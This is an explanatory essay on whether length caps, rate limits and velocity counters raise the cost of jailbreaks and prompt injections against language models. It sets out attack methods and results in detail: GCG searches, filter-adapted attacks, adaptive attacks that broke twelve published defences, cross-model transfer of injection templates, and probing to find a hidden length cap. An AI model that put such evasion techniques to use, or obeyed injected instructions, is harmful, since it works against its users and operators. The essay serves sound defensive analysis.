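# Length Caps, Rate Limits and Velocity Counters Against Adaptive Attackers on Language Models

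## What the limits are and what it means to raise an attacker's cost

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to theirs through chat products and programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's own software send requests. They train the models to refuse certain requests, such as help with weapons or break-ins, and some users look for ways around the refusals. Operators respond partly by checking what requests and answers mean. They also use cruder measures called structural controls, which limit the form or volume of use without judging what a request means. Examples are a maximum input length, a maximum number of requests per customer, and a maximum number of suspicious events before an account loses access. Banks, e-mail providers and login pages relied on similar limits long before language models existed.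 Then as now, an attacker who ran into a limit could often change one thing and carry on.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help that its makers trained or configured it to refuse. In December 2023 a visitor to a Chevrolet dealer's website told the sales chatbot, which ran on ChatGPT, to agree with any statement a customer made. The chatbot then agreed to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar and called this a legally binding offer, according to the AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville* entry.

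In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads as part of its job, and those instructions turn the model against its user's purpose. In May 2026, a software developer tired of automated recruitment messages added an instruction to a LinkedIn profile that any AI reading it should use the address "My Lord" and the English of the year 900. At least one recruiter's message arrived in that form, as Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio to force recruitment spam* reported.

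*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, from injections, in which an outsider works against the user. The difference matters for any limit on accounts because an attacker who plants an injection sends requests only while developing it, and afterwards the victims send them. The recruiter's software, for example, sent the request that produced the Old English, so a limit would have counted it against the recruiter.

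### Length caps

Models process text in tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. A thousand tokens make roughly 750 English words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the reply. A length cap is a smaller maximum that the operator sets.

Operators can cap the length of a message, a conversation or an output. A message cap rejects or cuts any incoming message with too many tokens. This can hinder attacks that need long prompts, such as many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies. A conversation cap limits the total number of tokens or turns, after which the user must start again with an empty history. This can hinder attacks that lead a model towards a forbidden answer in small steps. An output cap stops the reply after a set number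 of tokens, which limits how much an attacker gets from one successful attempt. It gives no protection if the attacker can change it. Customers choose the value of the max_tokens setting described in Anthropic's *Rate limits*, for example.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated attack, searches for a string of apparent nonsense that makes a model comply with a harmful request when appended to it. The string is only 20 tokens long, so no practical length cap would block it. But Nasr and colleagues put finding it at 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each), so a limit on the number of requests could obstruct the search.

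### Rate limits

A rate limit is a maximum number of requests or tokens per account, address or key in a given period. The three common ways to count them treat bursts differently.

A fixed window counts requests in each period, for example a clock minute, and resets to zero when the next one begins. With a limit of 60 a minute, a customer can send 60 requests in the last second of one minute and 60 in the first second of the next, or 120 in two seconds. A sliding window prevents this by counting requests from the past 60 seconds, but it requires storing more than one number per customer.

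A token bucket limits how fast a customer can send requests. Each token is permission to send one request, not a piece of text. The bucket holds at most *B* tokens and gains *r* per second until it is full. Each request uses one token, and the system refuses requests when the bucket is empty. A customer can therefore send at most *B* + *rt* requests in any *t* seconds. A smaller *B* limits bursts and forces a more even pace.

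Anthropic applies separate token buckets to requests, input tokens and output tokens. In December 2026 its lowest standard tier allowed an organisation 4,000 requests a minute to the model Claude Opus 5.5. At that rate, a search of 256,000 queries would take 64 minutes. (This only gives the scale. GCG itself needs access to a model's internals, so an attacker would run it on a downloaded model, where no provider's limit applies.) The same tier's monthly spending cap of $500 would restrict such a search much more than the request rate, because it would cover all 256,000 queries only if each cost less than a fifth of a cent.

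Anthropic may start new organisations below its standard limits, which it describes as part of its prevention of fraud and abuse. A separate "ramp limit" holds each minute's token use to the recent peak plus an increment, so a sudden surge in use fails even if it stays under the nominal limit. However, input cached from an earlier request does not count towards the default input-token limit. In Anthropic's example, a customer whose input is 80 percent cached gets 10 million tokens a minute through a limit of 2 million. An attacker who resends one long prompt and varies only the ending would benefit in the same way.

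### Velocity counters

A velocity counter is a running count of events of one kind that triggers an action at a threshold. Such counters are familiar from payment fraud, where thieves test stolen card numbers with tiny purchases to learn which still work. At the peak of a wave of these attempts in 2022, Stripe, a payment company, blocked more than 20 million a day. PayPal's *Risk Threshold Rules* describes a typical defence, which rejects card checks once seven or more come from the same customer e-mail within 15 minutes. The seventh check and any after it fail until the window ends and the count resets to zero. A thief who knows the rule can still test six cards per window, or 576 a day, from one e-mail address, and can then use a second address.

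The choice of key, meaning the thing whose events the counter adds up, matters as much as the threshold. Stripe's *Supported attributes* list counts per card, e-mail, IP address, customer, billing address and shipping address, over an hour, a day, a week and all time. An attacker who switches to a new e-mail address resets only the e-mail count. WPForms, a tool for building web forms, can instead count failed cards across all visitors to a site and then block every card payment until the window expires. An attacker can't avoid that block by changing identity, but it also stops honest customers from paying by card.

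Operators of language models use counters of the same design. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets an error and a warning, and it loses access to the model if it continues past a stated period, usually seven days. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach a stable code to each of their own users, so that OpenAI can block one person. Without such codes, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the entire organisation can temporarily lose access because of suspicious activity. As a milder measure, OpenAI may run extra checks on everything an account sends after many recent requests that look risky, and it lifts them once recent activity subsides. Anthropic likewise bases its warnings to API customers on continuing levels of violation across the whole account.

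Unlike caps and rate limits, some velocity counters depend on judgements about content. A count of sign-ups per payment card needs no such judgement, but a count of flags does, because a flag records that an automatic check judged a request or answer suspicious. If the check misses an attack, the flag count does not rise.

### Cheap to run, blind to meaning

An operator can enforce a limit on every request with negligible computation, because each check only compares the request against a stored number or short list for that customer. Checking the meaning of a text requires running another model. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) approximates the number of operations a model performs on a text as twice its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) times the number of tokens. The model used to judge answers in that paper has 8 billion parameters and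 read about 2,000 tokens per verdict, which comes to about 32 trillion operations each time.

These limits take less compute because they ignore content. A length cap treats a lawyer's 50-page contract and a 50-page jailbreak the same way. Clever phrasing defeats models that judge meaning, but it can't get an 11,000-token prompt past a 10,000-token cap. The limits also block honest heavy users, though, and they don't stop an attack that fits within them.

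### What an attack costs

The work factor of a protection, a term used in computer security since at least 1975, is the effort needed to defeat it compared with the resources of the likely attacker. A four-letter password has 456,976 possibilities. A machine that tries a million a second can test them all in less than half a second, but a login page that accepts only ten guesses an hour extends the search to more than five years without making the password any stronger.

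Jailbreaks are harder to price, because nobody can list the possible prompts and count how many an attacker must try. The cost does fall into parts, though:

- Development: finding a prompt or method that works.
- Fees: what the operator charges per query.
- Labour: the hours people spend writing prompts, reading answers and managing accounts.
- Elapsed time: 10,000 attempts at 100 a day take 100 days from one account.
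- Lost accounts: the price of a replacement, spread over the attempts it survives.
- Legal risk: the chance of prosecution or a lawsuit, times the damage it would do.

Suppose an attack costs *D* to develop and the resulting method works for *k* harmful requests, while each attempt costs *c* in fees and labour and succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others. Each success then costs about *D*/*k* + *c*/*s*, not counting delay, lost accounts and legal risk. At one cent an attempt and a success rate of 2 percent, the second term is 50 cents. If development took $5,000 and the method works once, almost all of the cost is development. If it works 10,000 times, development also comes to 50 cents per success. A universal jailbreak, one that works on many different harmful requests, is therefore worth much more to an attacker than a prompt that happens to work once. The formula also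 shows why an attack success rate, the share of targeted requests on which an attack succeeds, means little without the number of attempts.

An attacker motivated by profit stops when the expected cost exceeds the expected gain. Ehghaghi and colleagues use this rule to argue that a defender should aim to raise the "adversarial cost floor" high enough to deter realistic attackers, and need not be perfectly robust. The rule doesn't fit every attacker. A state-backed group may value a single success very highly, have a budget too large for query fees to matter, and have little fear of prosecution. Other people enjoy the work and hardly mind the labour. Neither the one-dollar Tahoe nor the Old English recruiter involved a profit, so the rule would not have predicted either.

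Attackers also differ in how far they adapt. An adaptive attacker knows or learns the defence and changes method to suit it. Nasr and colleagues test defences against adaptive attackers and deliberately give them large computing resources, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much breaking it costs. They don't consider a defence computationally secure if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. The same defence may still stop a fraudster with a $200 budget.

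### One attack or the total harm

Two questions are easy to run together: did this attack become dearer, and did total harm fall? The first can have a clear yes while the second has a no, because of displacement, the move of an attack to something else after a control arrives. It takes five forms:

- Method: a short prompt replaces a long one, or a patient human replaces a script.
- Account: the attacker spreads requests over several accounts or opens new ones.
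- Time: the attacker slows down, or waits for a counter to reset.
- Target: the attacker picks a different victim, or a different kind of harm.
- Model: the attacker goes to another provider, or downloads a model and runs it where no operator is counting.

A rational attacker takes the cheapest route available, so a limit can raise the attacker's cost only to that of the next cheapest route. If routes cost *c*₁ < *c*₂ < *c*₃ and a control raises *c*₁, the attacker's new cost is the smaller of the new *c*₁ and *c*₂. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured three routes into one open model with 8 billion parameters, Tulu 3 at an intermediate stage of its training. Succeeding on half of a set of harmful requests took about 41 trillion operations per request with ready-made templates, about 80 trillion with rewriting by a second model, and about 521 trillion with GCG. A control that stopped the templates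 completely would roughly double the compute an attacker needs, while one that stopped only GCG would add nothing, even if it did well in a test against GCG alone. The compute needed to breach a single model also varied by up to about five times from one category of harm to another, which bears on displacement between targets.

Displacement may be incomplete, because some attackers will not bother with the second route and others will get less out of it. How many give up depends on the attackers and cannot be worked out from the limit alone.

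There are three views on how well limits can be expected to work. The first is that cheap limits deter most attackers, because most want an easy gain and leave when they can't get one. The second is that adaptive attackers get around structural controls at little extra cost, so limits change the form of attacks but hardly change their number. The third is that limits achieve little by themselves and work only by forcing attackers to make enough attempts that defenders can detect them and remove accounts that are costly to replace.

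## The view that cheap limits deter most attackers

On this view, most attackers want a return and have little to spend, and attacks on text take a lot of searching. A limit can therefore deter them by making an attack cost more than it brings in, even if the attack remains possible. A cost too small for an honest user to notice adds up for someone who sends a million requests.

In the earlier example, each attempt costs one cent and 2 percent succeed, so each success costs the attacker 50 cents on average. If a success earns 60 cents, a limit that halves the success rate makes the attack unprofitable by raising the cost per success to a dollar. The attacker ought to quit, even though one attempt in a hundred would still succeed.

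### Charging senders in computation

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, applied this reasoning to e-mail. They rejected postage because it would also discourage messages between friends. They proposed instead that the sender's computer solve a puzzle derived from the message, the time and the destination, and that the recipient's mail program discard any message without a solution.

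The puzzle must be moderately hard to solve and very easy to check. Dwork and Naor give the example of a puzzle that takes ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. This would barely delay a personal letter, but a million advertisements would occupy one machine for 116 days. The puzzle must also resist amortisation, meaning that a thousand solutions must take about a thousand times as much work as one. Dwork and Naor warned against one family of puzzles because a bulk sender could do some preparatory work once and then solve each new puzzle with little effort.

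Adam Back proposed a similar scheme, hashcash, in 1997 without knowing of their work. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits that nobody can predict without computing it. *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a version in which the sender tries random values until the hash of the recipient's address and the value begins with *k* zeros. This takes 2^*k* tries on average, or about a million for *k* = 20, and the recipient checks the result with a single hash. Back also saw that requiring this computation deters attackers with some motives better than others. It may be enough to limit spam, but a determined saboteur could spend a year computing values that are all valid on the same day and use them to overload a server.

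A per-account rate limit resembles these schemes, except that an attacker with a thousand accounts gets a thousand times the allowance. Back himself remarked that a single client can easily pose as many. A spammer who does so under a puzzle scheme saves no computation, because every puzzle still has to be solved. Even so, critics later calculated that per-message puzzles could not stop spammers without also hurting some legitimate senders.

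### Why many weak targets go unattacked

If small obstacles deter attackers, many easy targets should go unattacked. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, argued that the internet has many such targets. They cited a survey in which about 20 percent of users had chosen a pet's name or a significant date as a password, and estimates that fewer than 5 percent of users a year have an account hijacked.

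Their explanation is that an attacker who goes after a crowd has to make a profit on the whole crowd. Write *p*ᵢ for the chance that user *i* falls for an attack, *G*ᵢ for what the attacker would gain from that user, *F* for the chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud anyway, and *C*(*N*) for the cost of attacking *N* users. The attack pays only if

(1 − *F*) × Σ *p*ᵢ*G*ᵢ > *C*(*N*).

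Suppose that 1 percent of bank customers use their dog's name as a password, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1 percent of customers and the bank username for 1 percent. Multiplying these rates gives an attacker access to one account per million customers. An attack this simple will also occur to other people. If 100 attackers try it, they all get into the same account, and if they split the $100 it holds, each earns $1 for searching through a million customers. A customer who uses their dog's name is safe because too few others do the same to make the attack worthwhile.

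This is the best support for the deterrence view because it explains a large and familiar fact. It applies to attackers who want money and don't care who they take it from. Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, and those who target a particular victim. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, accepts that defending against every possible attack is appropriate in high-assurance settings, but objects to it as a model for two billion ordinary users.

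Some of the missing attacks have also moved to easier targets. Researchers found a way to use European chip cards without the correct PIN, but Florêncio and Herley saw no reason for thieves to use it while European shops accepted American cards that had no such protection. A bank that looked only at its own PIN fraud would therefore have overestimated how well the PIN deterred thieves.

Two parts of the argument don't apply well to jailbreaks. The dog's-name attack fails because customers differ, but millions of people use the same language model, so a prompt that works for one of them will often work for the rest. And 100 people can use the same jailbreak without any of them getting a worse answer, at least until the operator notices, whereas 100 thieves would have to divide one bank balance. The argument applies better to prompt injection, where an attacker may send one hidden instruction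 to many people's assistants without knowing which are vulnerable or have access to anything valuable.

### Why simple filters looked stronger for text than for images

For language models, early support for this view came from tests of perplexity filters. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the tokens is *p*, the perplexity is 1/*p*, so ordinary prose scores low and gibberish scores high. Although such a filter is neither a length cap nor a rate limit, it is similar to them because it measures the form of a prompt without judging what the prompt requests.

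Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a perplexity filter against GCG, the automated search for a nonsense string described earlier, in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their test set, so that only the added string could trigger the filter. GCG succeeded on 79 percent of requests to the model Vicuna and 96 percent to Guanaco without the filter. At most 1 percent of the attack prompts got past the filter on any of the five models tested.

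The researchers then let the attacker adapt by searching for a string that both worked and had low perplexity, with an adjustable weight on low perplexity. At a weight of 0.1, nearly all the strings passed the simple filter, but only about a fifth passed a stricter one that checked every stretch of ten tokens. A higher weight made the attack useless. When the string was cut from 20 tokens to ten, the attack's success rate rose from 32 to 52 percent, and about a third of the strings passed the stricter filter, up from about a fifth.

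This surprised researchers who knew the history of image attacks. Someone attacking an image classifier can change thousands of pixel values by tiny amounts and may succeed after a single gradient evaluation, which calculates the direction to move each value. Someone attacking a language model through text can only replace whole tokens, and the available methods needed thousands of model evaluations. Jain and colleagues estimated that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision. They proposed judging defences against an attacker with limited computation, and argued that a defence is worth having if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs, even if it does nothing else.

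The filter also rejected some honest users' prompts, on average about 6 percent of ordinary instructions in its simple form and 9 percent in its stricter one. Jain and colleagues considered this too many to drop outright, and suggested sending flagged prompts to further checks or using them to help identify malicious users. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) nevertheless described a low false-alarm rate as one of the method's attractions. It also reported the sceptics' objection that a resourceful attacker fails against such defences only for practical reasons. That objection is compatible with the deterrence view, which holds that practical obstacles are enough to stop most attackers.

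Readable attacks were a more serious problem for perplexity filters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reported that when Google tested such a filter on its Gemini models, it worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings but poorly against one that writes ordinary sentences. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also trigger the filter. Researchers still use perplexity filters as a standard test for new attacks, including the one in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026).

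### What happened when attackers adapted properly

Jain and colleagues warned that text attacks might improve quickly. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, showed how much difference a better attack makes.

The filter uses counts of adjacent token pairs, called bigrams, instead of a neural network. The counts come from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and forum posts. The probability of a token given the one before it is the number of times the pair occurs divided by the number of times the first token occurs, with one added to each pair's count so that unseen pairs don't get a probability of zero. The filter slides an eight-token window along the prompt and computes the perplexity of the seven pairs inside. It rejects the prompt if any window reaches 38,276, meaning that its pairs have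 a typical probability of one in 38,276 or less. That threshold lets through 99.9 percent of normal text, and checking a prompt takes little more than table lookups.

Boreiko and colleagues ran five known attacks on ten open models, using 300 harmful requests. Two of the attacks, GCG and a random search called PRS, produce odd-looking strings. PRS puts the request in a fixed template and keeps changing tokens in an added string. The filter reduced the success of the original versions of both attacks to practically zero.

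The adapted version of GCG used only replacement tokens that would pass the filter. The adapted PRS drew its changes from the 100,000 most likely bigrams and kept a change only if it passed the filter and brought the model closer to complying. The other three attacks, which were already designed to produce fluent text, discarded candidates that failed the filter.

| Attack | How it builds a prompt | Average success, no filter | Average success, adapted to the filter |
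|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Template plus a string found by random search | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | String found with the help of the model's gradients | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Readable text placed before the request | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Text added after the request, token by token | 10% | 10% |

A filter that looked perfect against the original PRS lowered the adapted version's success rate by seven percentage points. The effect varied by model. Its success rate fell from 82 to 63 percent on Llama2-7b, but only from 97 to 96 percent on the newer Llama3.1-8b.

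A smaller test on Llama2-7b, with 50 requests, compared the bigram filter with the older kind, in which the target model scores the prompt. It also measured how much computation an attack needed.

| Filter | Success of PRS | Median operations per attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bigram filter | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Model scores its own input | 62% | 23.4 × 10¹⁶ |

The older filter made the attack take almost seven times as much computation as it did with no filter, yet it stopped no more attacks than the bigram filter did. Boreiko and colleagues warn that a researcher with a fixed computing budget would use it up before the attack succeeded, record a failure and report that the model was robust. They say the low success rates in Jain and colleagues' paper gave a false sense of security for this reason.

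On the deterrence view, though, a filter succeeds if it makes an attack expensive, whatever the reason for the expense. But the expense here was small. If a rented processor performs 100 trillion useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, the attack costs about 30 cents without a filter, 45 cents with the bigram filter and $2 with the older one. Larger models would cost more to attack, but for this one even a sevenfold increase deters only attackers who expect to earn less than a few dollars from a success.

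A stricter threshold stopped more attacks. When the filter let through only 95 percent of normal text, PRS had difficulty succeeding on more than a quarter of requests to Llama2-7b. But few operators would want to reject 5 percent of legitimate prompts, and rejection rates were already much higher in some languages. At the original threshold, the filter rejected 29 percent of the legitimate test requests in German and 69 percent in Finnish, compared with 0.3 percent in English.

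### Safeguards built for the ordinary attacker

Some deployed safeguards are explicitly meant to deter attackers. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are models that check conversations for dangerous content. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes them as meant to resist lower-skilled people with smaller query budgets and less time to develop an attack. AISI broke them with an automated method that used 660,000 queries and cost about $330. The fees would have deterred hardly anyone, but the method had taken months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. AISI also used accounts that were exempt from bans. A specialist team's success doesn't mean that the classifiers failed at their stated aim.

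The weakest premise in this argument is that attacks on text require a lot of effort. Measurements of that effort reflect only the best method anyone has tried so far. The effort required can fall sharply when someone finds a better method, just as attack success rates rose from their low 2023 levels when better methods were found.

An attacker can also spread the work of developing a universal jailbreak over every use of it, whereas Dwork and Naor insisted on work that could not be spread this way. Anyone who gets a copy of the jailbreak skips that work entirely, and AISI withheld some details of its method to slow such copying. Limits deter more reliably when they add work or expense to every request, so they do much more against someone who wants to generate millions of fraudulent messages than against someone who needs a single dangerous answer.

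The view concerns what most attackers will bother to do, so a laboratory break can't refute it. It would be refuted if operators introduced a limit and the number of successful attacks by poorly funded attackers, counted across methods, accounts and competing models, fell at first but was back at its old level a few weeks later. The limit would then have inconvenienced these attackers without deterring them. An operator's count of its own blocked requests couldn't settle the matter, because it would look much the same whether attackers had given up or switched to another method, account or model.

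## The view that adaptive attackers go round them

On the second view, attackers who run into a limit find out what it forbids and switch to another method, so the operator sees fewer long prompts or fewer busy accounts while the harm stays about the same.

The argument is that an operator has to put a rule into service before the attack arrives, so the attacker can plan around it. Fixed rules are also easy to learn. Suppose a chatbot rejects any message above a secret length, somewhere below 16,384 tokens. An attacker can send 8,192 tokens of harmless text, see whether it gets through, and keep halving the remaining range, finding the exact cap in fourteen messages. The threshold of a velocity counter is harder to find because the attacker can't see which requests raised a flag, but one suspended account gives a rough idea of where it is.

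Attackers lose little by obeying a rule if their attack doesn't need what it forbids. A thief limited to testing six cards in 15 minutes can still test cards within that limit. Once somebody finds a way round a rule, others can copy it. Operators may not notice how weak their rule is, because researchers often test a defence with attacks that predate it and aren't designed to avoid it.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapted

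The main evidence comes from Nasr and colleagues, a group that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In October 2025 they reported attacks on 12 published defences from four families:

- Prompting: the developer adds wording to the model's input. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after any outside text. Spotlighting and RPO also belong here.
- Training: the developer trains the model on examples of attacks, as in Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
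- Filtering: a second model classifies inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor do this.
- Secret knowledge: the defender runs a hidden test that should expose a manipulated model, as in Data Sentinel and MELON.

Every attack repeated the same cycle of proposing prompts, scoring them, keeping the best and revising them. The researchers ran this cycle in four ways. The first used gradients, as GCG does. The second used reinforcement learning to reward an attacker model for prompts that worked. That model was also given the description of the defence from the paper that proposed it. The third was an evolutionary search in which one model rewrote promising prompts and another graded them from 1 to 10, with at most 800 queries per task. The fourth used human attackers, with more than 500 people entering an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

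Attack success rates exceeded 90 percent against most of the defences, although most of the originally reported rates were near zero. The rate against MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2 percent to 96 percent, and the attack on Circuit Breakers succeeded every time. Among the filters, attacks succeeded least often against PIGuard, at 71 percent.

Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If both runs take the same action, the outside text probably caused it. On Llama-3.3-70B, the attacker's search succeeded in 76 percent of cases without this information. After the researchers told the attacker how MELON works, it soon found instructions that took effect only in the first run, and success rose to 95 percent.

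Much of the testing used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, which are models that use tools such as e-mail to carry out work. The table compares AgentDojo's built-in fixed attack with the evolutionary search on two models. The query counts stop at the first success and leave out tasks where the search failed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: search | Median queries |
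|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack scored zero in every row, including the one with no defence. A developer who tested Spotlighting with that attack would have seen a perfect result, but couldn't have told from it whether Spotlighting worked.

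Human testers defeated every challenge in the competition. People together broke all 29 of the scenarios that both they and the search attempted, while the search had a 69 percent success rate. But the best individual to try all 29 broke 75 percent of them, and most submissions failed. Against MELON, no more than 2.4 percent of submissions worked on any of the six models in the challenge.

Later tests mostly found the same gap between old and adapted attacks, though its size varied. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reported success rates of up to 50 percent for adapted attacks against defences that had looked strong against fixed ones. In *AutoDojo* (2026), adaptation raised the success rate against the DRIFT defence only from 2.6 to 6.4 percent on GPT-4o-mini.

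### Why a day of computing is not much security

Nasr and colleagues accept the amount of computing such attacks require as enough protection only when it exceeds what current technology can deliver. They do not accept it for systems that a cluster of processors can break in a day.

A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine trying a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. By contrast, running a hundred rented processors for a day at $3 an hour each costs $7,200. That would deter a fraudster who hopes to make $200, but if the result is a universal jailbreak that works 10,000 times, the cost is 72 cents a use, and a better search method could lower it further.

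### Eight defences of agents

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had earlier reached a similar result for prompt injection alone in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences on agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The defences included detectors, a perplexity filter, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing of outside text and extra training.

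Without a defence, ordinary injections succeeded in 56 percent of 100 test cases on the Vicuna agent and 9 percent on the Llama agent. Most of the defences lowered the Vicuna figure, the best to 12 percent. The researchers then added to each injection a string they had optimised against the defence being tested. These adapted injections succeeded more than 50 percent of the time against every defence on both agents. One detector caught 61 percent of the ordinary injections, but only 1 percent of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10 percent on the Llama agent.

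Optimised strings are stronger attacks even when there is no defence, so part of this rise does not come from evasion. Results for the perplexity filter separate the two effects. On the Vicuna agent, strings optimised without accounting for the filter succeeded in 24 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent for strings optimised to account for it.

Zhan and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the models and defences and did not test defences in combination. Full access favours the attacker, but it is realistic for agents built on models that anyone can download and attack without a rate limit.

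### How one success spreads

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Only 3.2 percent succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but at least one attack succeeded against every model. The $40,000 prize pool works out at less than $5 per successful attack. The conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation before the point where their text would appear.

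One participant used a single template, with small changes, to tell models that they were inside a simulation. The 63 successful versions covered nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios. Attacks also transferred much better from strong models to weak ones than from weak to strong. The 44 attacks in the test set that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other competition models, whereas none of those that had worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus.

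Attackers can also reuse skill gained on one model against another. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small attacker model against a series of increasingly robust OpenAI models. It then succeeded on 47.3 percent of test cases within ten attempts against GPT-6-Luna, which was not used in its training. AgentDyn's standard fixed attack and the untrained attacker both scored zero. This is a problem for any limit on requests, because the attacker can do the long search on other models and then need only a few tries on the real target.

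Defenders can use the same technique to respond when attackers adapt. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker to which the company's earlier models were highly vulnerable. The Hacker News (2026) reported that after OpenAI used this attacker in training, GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer failures on a test of direct prompt injection than GPT-5.5, released four months earlier. An operator who relies on a length cap has less room to respond, because they can only change the limit.

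### Whether the result carries over to limits

Neither the 12 defences nor the eight included a length cap, a rate limit or a velocity counter. Most of them try to recognise malicious text or make the model ignore it, and they fail when a new phrasing fools them. A length cap can't be fooled by phrasing. An attacker has to keep prompts short to get past it, and the failure of a classifier doesn't show how much the attacker loses by doing so.

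A fixed rule can also survive an attacker who keeps adapting. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, in which an automated attacker tried to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A check in ordinary program code examined each reply before delivery and let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. The check blocked the leak itself, so the attacker had no harmless-looking substitute to switch to. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues more generally that lasting defences tend to rest on properties attackers can't easily change.

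The view that adaptive attackers go round these limits is more convincing for length caps than for rate limits. Many attacks work with short prompts, including those that use the 20-token strings GCG produces. But searching for a new attack always takes attempts, and a rate limit restricts those directly unless the attacker can make them from other accounts or on other models.

Nasr and colleagues set cost aside and leave the question of how cheaply such attacks could run to future research, but their query counts allow a rough estimate. The search rarely gained much after 100 to 200 queries. If an attacker gives up on a task after 200, each success on GPT-5 Mini would take about 125 queries without a defence and about 300 with Spotlighting, counting the queries used on failed tasks. At ten cents a query, Spotlighting raises the price of a success from about $12.50 to $30, before the cost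 of running the attacker's own models. Spotlighting therefore made the attacks more expensive without stopping them, although $30 would deter few people with a serious purpose.

A rate limit's effect on the same search would depend on where the operator sets it. If each query to an agent involves ten requests to the model, 200 queries take half a minute under a limit of 4,000 requests a minute. The same number of queries takes ten days on a chatbot that accepts 20 messages a day. *Fair ASR* (2026) argues that quotas and suspensions make calls to the target scarce, and that tests which treat them as unlimited misrepresent real attacks. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that a cap on attempts protected stronger models considerably but did little for weaker ones, which were often jailbroken within ten tries.

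Nasr and colleagues also concede something to the deterrence view. They call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a defence, because detectors are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. The same could be true of limits. The experiments show that determined attackers can get past many defences, but they did not measure how many attackers are determined.

### False assurance and the alternative of containment

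Critics also argue that weak defences do harm by making people feel safe. Nasr and colleagues say that success on fixed tests gives "only a false sense of security", and *PIArena* (2026) uses almost the same words. An operator who sees limits block thousands of requests might conclude that the system is secure and give the model access to things it should not have.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises developers to assume that someone may take control of the model and to put their effort into ordinary code that restricts what it can then do. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command, and programmers can prevent this by keeping commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far.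 The article also warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a simple test. Without human supervision, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things in one session: read untrusted material, reach private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside. An e-mail assistant that can do all three could read a malicious message, collect the user's private mail and send it to the attacker. If it can write only to trusted recipients, it can't send the mail to the attacker even if the injection works. In *New prompt injection papers*, Simon Willison (simonw, 2025) took the failure of the 12 defences as a strong argument for this rule.

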